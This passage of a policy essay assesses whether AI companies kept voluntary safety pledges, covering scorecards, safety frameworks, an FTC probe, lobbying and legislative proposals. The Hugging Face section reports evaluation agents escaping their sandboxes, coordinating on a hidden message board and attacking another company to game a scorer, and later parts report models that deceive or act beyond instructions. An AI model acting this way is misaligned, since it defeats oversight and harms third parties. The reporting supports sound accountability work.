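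Wang and colleagues scored this promise on two indicators, one for setting up a new AI bounty and one for extending an existing one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got both points. Google got one point because it had extended its existing programme to cover attacks on generative AI but had not set up a separate one. Salesforce said it had kept the promise and cited its bounty programme against AI-powered cyber threats, but it got no points because it had never specified that the programme covered its own AI systems.

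But the White House text says "or", so Google, which had done one of the two things, arguably kept its promise in full. If either is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

Eight of the 16 companies still lack adequate evidence of keeping a simple, inexpensive promise. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the missing evidence, because people have to know about a reward to claim it.

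### Which promises companies kept

All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses that they prohibited or advised against. Only five published tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

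Companies had a reason to describe their models' abilities even without a promise, because the descriptions also advertise the models. The pattern fits the theory that inexpensive, visible measures spread more readily through voluntary action than expensive or private ones. The fit is imperfect, because bug bounties are also inexpensive and visible.

The 92% average for identifying AI-made content is inflated because half of the companies had no audio or image models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Several of them sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that had written a shared technical standard for labelling content, so the work was already under way.

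Companies did poorly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average score of 17%. A thief who copies the weights has the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The 17% average leaves out Palantir, a data company that Wang and colleagues did not think was training frontier models. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks by default, and including that score raises the average to 23%.

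### A pledge to protect elections

In February 2024 in Munich, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight pledges included detecting such content, responding to it and telling the public what they were doing. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported. The center, a law and policy institute in New York, counted three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update for the accord's website and the center's own request to all 27.

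About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times. On average, a company's report covered about two-thirds of the eight pledges.

The reports also varied in substance. Google reported a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while the social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without saying what they did about it.

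The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, so its ratings are generous to the companies that replied. Its findings about the companies that did not reply are more reliable, because informing the public was itself one of the pledges. Many more companies answered a senator than a research institute, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that industrial plants kept their promises better under close regulatory attention, though a single letter is weak evidence.

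Nobody can tell from this whether the accord protected any voters. There is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that may be because the companies' precautions helped or because the threat was smaller than people feared. For future accords, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common pool for independent audits, much like the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial.

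### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025.

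Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had none as of late 2025, including Inflection, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. So about three in five signatories kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework, and some of them did so late.

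*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Those industries have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But the field's youth is a weaker explanation for the gap between the companies themselves. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. Companies could borrow most governance practices from other industries without new science, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

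The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for anyone trying to hold a company to its promises. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so a company can keep its promise without pausing. They also often leave unclear who has the final say. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

Companies can also rewrite a framework. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Index's reviewers complained that companies were changing the standards they had set for themselves.

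On a strict reading, a company that changes its pledge before reaching the danger level has not broken it. The change is also defensible, since one developer's pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the Seoul promise was supposed to bind a company when keeping it became difficult, and a company that can remove the limit as it gets close is hardly bound. Stelling and colleagues noted that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company logs and explains each change.

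### Grading the companies as a whole

The Index covers much more than promises. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including benchmark results, news reports and the companies' own documents. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. One area, existential safety, concerns plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

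| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | No |

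The four companies that did not answer the survey finished in the bottom four places. Careless companies may also tend to avoid questions, but answering the survey was itself one of the 37 indicators, and answers gave the reviewers more to credit. This makes it hard to separate openness from safety in these grades.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have graded more leniently or cared less about existential safety, but the same companies would probably have come out ahead. A simple average of the published grades puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order with or without the existential safety grade, so the order is more trustworthy than the grades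 themselves.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has a point that customers control the safeguards once they have downloaded a model. But this doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, when Meta, which also released open-weight models, had published one.

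*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by researchers at Stanford, measures only what developers disclose about the general-purpose models that others build on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. But the researchers also made the test harder and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop in the average is not a reliable measure of how much disclosure declined, if it did.

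Comparing companies within the 2025 edition avoids that problem. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for transparency about how they built their models. Business customers may be demanding answers that ordinary users don't ask for, but four companies are too few to be sure.

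### What the scores leave out

A zero in Wang and colleagues' study means they found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. This matters most for model weights, where a company may have excellent security and good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Silence about testing for dangers is harder to defend, because companies also committed in the White House text to publish their testing procedures.

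A company can also score well without being safe. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even where other conduct contradicted it, because "protecting children" was too vague to support a stricter test.

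Companies sometimes rated themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted only information that wasn't public, though they still gave Meta credit through the Frontier Model Forum. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside the actions it has taken, but added that the page doesn't show whether those actions are enough.

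None of these scorecards can show that the promises changed anything. The top four companies in the Future of Life Institute's ranking all made the White House commitments in July 2023, and the bottom five never did. This is weak evidence that pledges work, because the top four are large American companies with reputations to protect in Washington and might have published just as much without a pledge. Of the bottom five, three are Chinese, one is French, and the other, xAI, had only just started in July 2023.

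A fair test of whether the promises changed companies' behavior would need data on the same companies before they signed, or on similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for chemical plants. As a partial remedy for AI, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report on what it has done six months after making a promise, though someone would still have to check the report.

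### When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face a legal case, because American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces that ban, so Wheeler expected it to police the White House commitments. The FTC generally has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

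If a developer told business customers that outside experts test every model before release, then skipped the test for one model, the FTC could compare the claim with the company's records. A typical case ends in an order to stop the practice, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order. A promise to "empower" safety teams would be much harder to enforce, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. The FTC would also have a weak case over a pledge the company openly withdrew, unless the company had never intended to keep it or continued to advertise it afterwards.

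The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The 50-page demand to each company covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The marketing materials are relevant because a deception case requires evidence of both what a company said and what it did.

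On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands and that it would contact more organisations later. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a particular promise, and its investigations can be slow. In 2023 it began examining whether ChatGPT violated consumer-protection law, and Claims Journal (2025) described that inquiry as still open more than two years later. By then OpenAI had replaced the models it was selling when the inquiry began.

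Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes no safety framework gives the FTC fewer statements to test. The first two companies to receive subpoenas had the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's Index, though their size and recent incidents probably explain the subpoenas better than their promises do. Publishing no framework is riskier where the law requires one, as California's now does for large frontier developers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, though Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

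## What AI companies did when safety conflicted with speed

Publishing a safety framework requires little of a company, but following it can mean holding back a product while rivals sell theirs. Several episodes since 2023 show what companies did when they faced that choice. Most involve OpenAI, whose internal disputes have become public unusually often. A single case can show that something is possible, such as a company cancelling a model because it failed a safety test, but not how often it happens.

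### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. The directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors, so in principle they could stop a profitable project they thought dangerous. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

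Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* for The Economist in May 2024. They had once hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself. But they now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to step in.

OpenAI's new board disputed their account. OpenAI had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions.

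The crisis showed that a board's legal authority may not be enough to enforce its decisions, but if WilmerHale was right, it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would choose profit over safety. The directors had full authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out once the staff and the main investor opposed the decision. Many employees also expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board that tried to halt a dangerous model would face the same staff and investor, with the same interests. It might do better if it explained its decision, since the directors in 2023 gave almost no reasons in public.

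### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to have particular safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached certain levels of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, called the original policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

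Two people at Anthropic gave different reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make binding commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

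Kaplan's reason is competition, which only a rule that also covers rivals would address. Karnofsky's reason resembles what happened at the German banks, whose estimates of risk fell once those estimates determined how much capital they needed. Anthropic could have dealt with that problem on its own by letting an outside body, rather than people who stood to lose from a pause, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. A pause would still have been expensive.

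Just before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

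Having two documents keeps a company's most detailed promises voluntary. This may have an innocent explanation, since any lawyer would advise a client to promise less where a breach brings a fine. A law that makes companies keep their own rules, without saying what the rules must contain, gives them a reason to write weaker ones.

### Releases that critics said broke the rules

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal committee recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

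In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate ones. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework.

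The company replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company released the model without a reliable way to tell whether the condition applied. It could have assumed that the ability was present until it had a good test, but it resolved the doubt in favour of release. The complaint does not allege that the release hurt anyone, but it does establish that nobody outside OpenAI could decide between the two readings before the model went on sale.

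Gallagher describes two similar disputes. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later that Google had run additional ones.

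The Midas Project chooses which companies to criticise and how to present the evidence. But the xAI case needs little interpretation, because the limit and the score were published only a week apart. Google may well have done everything it promised except disclose it at the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began with a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each copy of a model worked on a separate virtual computer, without access to the internet or to the other copies. Many copies got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data.

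METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack, though nobody had told them to. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the exercises were scored so they could fool the automatic scorer. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198.

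OpenAI's chronology shows how long the problem had been visible:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an investigation, and later rebuild the affected system |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
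| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

Someone at OpenAI had seen the essential facts about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI has since said that some early signals should have brought a faster response. At Boeing, too, people knew about a danger, but the information never reached those who could have acted on it.

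OpenAI also had automated monitors of models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company later worked out that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack. In separate tests, it found that the instructions and controls it puts around ChatGPT for the public, which did not protect Hugging Face, can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

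### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as important training runs and its own staff's use of its best models. By this account, OpenAI misjudged where the danger was, a mistake that a careful company can also make.

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident to say that the newest models were not being monitored properly during testing. The Straits Times reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the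 models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

This is the most direct public evidence that a developer put a deadline ahead of a safeguard, and it rests on emails that the reporters saw. But staff at any large company raise many concerns, and journalists tend to look for the ones that came true. The evidence would be easier to judge if we knew how many similar warnings OpenAI received that year and how many it acted on. This selection problem doesn't apply to the missed signs of late May, because OpenAI reported them itself.

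METR could not settle the matter. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. The scope of their review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says no information important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000.

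METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem before the reforms. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the researchers in, which no law required, and for twice inviting them back when they needed more data. But investigators who depend on developers for future access are not fully independent.

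In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the company's investigation of the attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email using access it had given her for recruiting.

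OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The dismissals could matter either way. Staff had been the first to see the danger in this episode, and the three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. They also wrote that the company might use the affair to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

### The model OpenAI did not release

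OpenAI slowed down after the attack. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. It also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.

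A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI went further and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the main improvement over GPT-6 Astra was supposed to be in handling tasks without human help. This ability to work alone, which would have helped sell the model, was close to the tendency to act without checking back that made it unsafe.

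This is the strongest single example in favor of self-regulation. OpenAI's own staff tested the model, it failed, and the company gave up a flagship product even though no regulator had told it to. That counts against the view that developers will always release a finished model.

However, OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model. The decision would have been much harder without a successor so close behind. OpenAI also made it ten weeks after admitting its part in the attack, when a second failure would have been very damaging. In February, when the company was getting far less attention, it had interpreted its framework in the way that let GPT-5.3-Codex go ahead. The comparison is loose because the two models had different problems, but it is consistent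 with the view that scrutiny affected OpenAI's decision.

### Restraint at Anthropic and Moonshot

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in being believed. Outsiders can't measure a lost lead without knowing the schedule the company would otherwise have kept, which is private. Training runs also start late because chips or data aren't ready, so a delay alone doesn't show that a company slowed down for safety.

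Anthropic has begun to address this. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators would get continuing, employee-like access to the company, and some had started work by November. Evaluators with this access could see the original schedule and the reasons for changing it. They might then be able to confirm the next delay, but they could do little to verify claims about earlier ones.

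In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The removal measurably reduced the model's hacking ability.

The method suits an open-weight model like this one because users can often train a model to stop refusing requests, while adding knowledge it never had takes suitable data and more work. Anyone can test how well the released model hacks, but only Moonshot can compare it with a version trained on the full data to see how much the company gave up.

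### When companies held back, and what it cost

The clearest pattern in these cases is that companies slowed down after an incident. OpenAI carried on through earlier warnings, then paused training and shelved a model after its agents had attacked another company. Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict this, since its firms slow down only when their own profits are in danger. Anthropic's old policy is the main exception. In 2023, well before any comparable incident, the company first promised to pause, but it dropped the policy before that promise had forced a long halt.

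The known losses were modest. OpenAI lost a few weeks and some computing power, and Moonshot lost some hacking ability in one model. OpenAI described its losses as great, and they may have been for a company in a close race. But none of these developers is known to have given up its place at the frontier for safety. The cases are good evidence that companies will accept small losses, but they don't show what companies would do if the safe choice meant falling a year behind.

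Rivals were slow to follow. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within a month Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was beginning to improve AI, and said every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. Access for outside evaluators then spread most easily, and the White House accord also encouraged it. This is only a small point in favour of the race to the top, because giving access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

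These cases are a skewed sample. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The staff warnings came out because someone showed emails to reporters, and OpenAI confirmed the fate of GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Amodei and Moonshot, by contrast, publicised their own restraint. A shortcut that harmed nobody would probably stay secret, and so would a model that a company fixed before anyone outside knew about it. Counting the public cases therefore can't show whether shortcuts or restraint are more common.

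METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly defied what developers or users intended. The Decoder reported that after the attack METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. A complete log would at least let researchers count the incidents. But if companies alone decided what to enter, the log would omit any incidents their staff failed to recognise or pass on, as happened at OpenAI in late May.

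## How AI companies have tried to shape the rules

AI companies try to influence regulation by paying lobbyists, funding election campaigns and writing proposals that legislators can adopt. Their spending is easy to count, but it is hard to tell from the totals what the companies got for it. The proposals are more informative because readers can check who would have to follow each rule.

### Lobbying and election spending

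Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. For 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million and Meta about $26 million. OpenAI had reported $260,000 for 2023.

Meta's lobbying total is a poor measure of its interest in AI, because it also covers subjects such as privacy and competition law. The reports list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. They also leave out much of companies' contact with officials. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can urge a senator to oppose a bill without being listed as a lobbyist.

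Election spending is much larger. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One called Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's bill on frontier developers.

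On 12 February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported that month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry.

These groups make their aims fairly clear by whom they support and attack, but it is much harder to tell what their money achieves. Donors often back candidates who already agree with them or would have won anyway, and nobody knows how a legislator would have voted without the money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules for data centres won in several states. The industry's spending evidently didn't produce the results it wanted everywhere, but party control is a poor measure of the influence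 of groups that supported candidates from both parties.

Spending can also discourage legislation in ways that no record shows. A legislator who sees a super PAC attack a colleague over an AI bill may decide not to introduce one.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

Documents are better evidence than lobbying totals because they show what a company wanted changed. In June 2023, TIME's Billy Perrigo reported what OpenAI had told European officials about the draft AI Act in 2022, before releasing ChatGPT. He had obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

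The draft placed its strictest duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classed as high-risk. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.

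Legislators dropped that amendment. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave general-purpose models some separate duties but did not treat them all as high-risk. OpenAI got much of what it asked for, but its lobbying may not have been the reason. Google and Microsoft had argued for similar changes, and some legislators may have reached the same view on their own. OpenAI's argument also had some merit, since the same model can write a birthday poem or sort job applications. Any success the lobbying had was partial, because the final Act, passed in 2024, put further duties on the most powerful general-purpose models.

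At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a month before TIME published the documents, Altman suggested licences for powerful models. Eight days later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, and two days after that he said it had no plans to leave. A company can consistently want licences for future models and lighter rules for existing ones. But Altman called for regulation in public, while OpenAI objected in private to the details, which determine what a company has to do.

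### What the developers proposed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the main American developers had set out much more of their positions in writing. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous, but they disagreed about how much power the government should hold.

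*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five companies. The table combines this comparison with Anthropic's later proposals. A dash means these sources give no clear position.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays for the checks | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and at least one independent evaluator, with a government agency able to test too | The government | The developer hires the evaluator | Congress overrides it only with a federal law at least as strong |
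| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks | The developer may pay | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or testers they license | The government, which could also block training | – | States can go further in most areas |
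| OpenAI's agenda | A federal testing centre, with independent audits | – | – | State laws serve as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google's plan | The developer certifies itself, and audit firms check it every year | Nobody has a general power to block | The industry | – |
| Microsoft's blueprint, 2023 | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A licensing body | – | – |
| Meta's essay | The government, using partly trained models | Nobody, before release | Companies supply models and technical staff | – |

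OpenAI wants the government to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal testing centre in the Commerce Department. OpenAI's agenda leaves open whether CAISI could stop a release. This matters because, without that power, a developer could publish a bad test result and still sell the model.

Google has proposed creating the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), funded by industry and supervised by the government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Officials would have no general power to refuse a model because it alarmed them. The annual audits would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process, so they would catch a company that skipped a promised test but not one that had promised very little.

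Microsoft's most detailed plan, from 2023, would require licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them. It would also give operators of critical infrastructure "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system. Suleyman's recent call for regulation is much less specific, so it is hard to say how much of the 2023 plan Microsoft still supports.

By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release in his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposes instead to give the government partly trained models and people who understand them. Officials might learn about a danger earlier than under the other plans, but they would have no power to act on it. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in Meta's proposal.

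Several of these plans depend on private evaluators, and few such firms exist. The Institute for Security and Technology, assessing a plan built around compulsory CAISI tests, noted that there are only about five frontier developers and thought the government could therefore do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It also warned that if developers may release a model whenever CAISI misses its deadline, understaffing at the agency would allow all of them to release models before testing is finished.

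### How Anthropic's request changed

Anthropic has published or circulated three quite different versions of the rules it wants. The first, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes that the government take the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

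According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The Gujarat trial suggests this could make a large difference, provided someone also rechecks the evaluators' work.

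In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that under this version, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

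If an evaluator discovered that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to prove its case, and the developer could go ahead with the release until a judge ordered it to stop.

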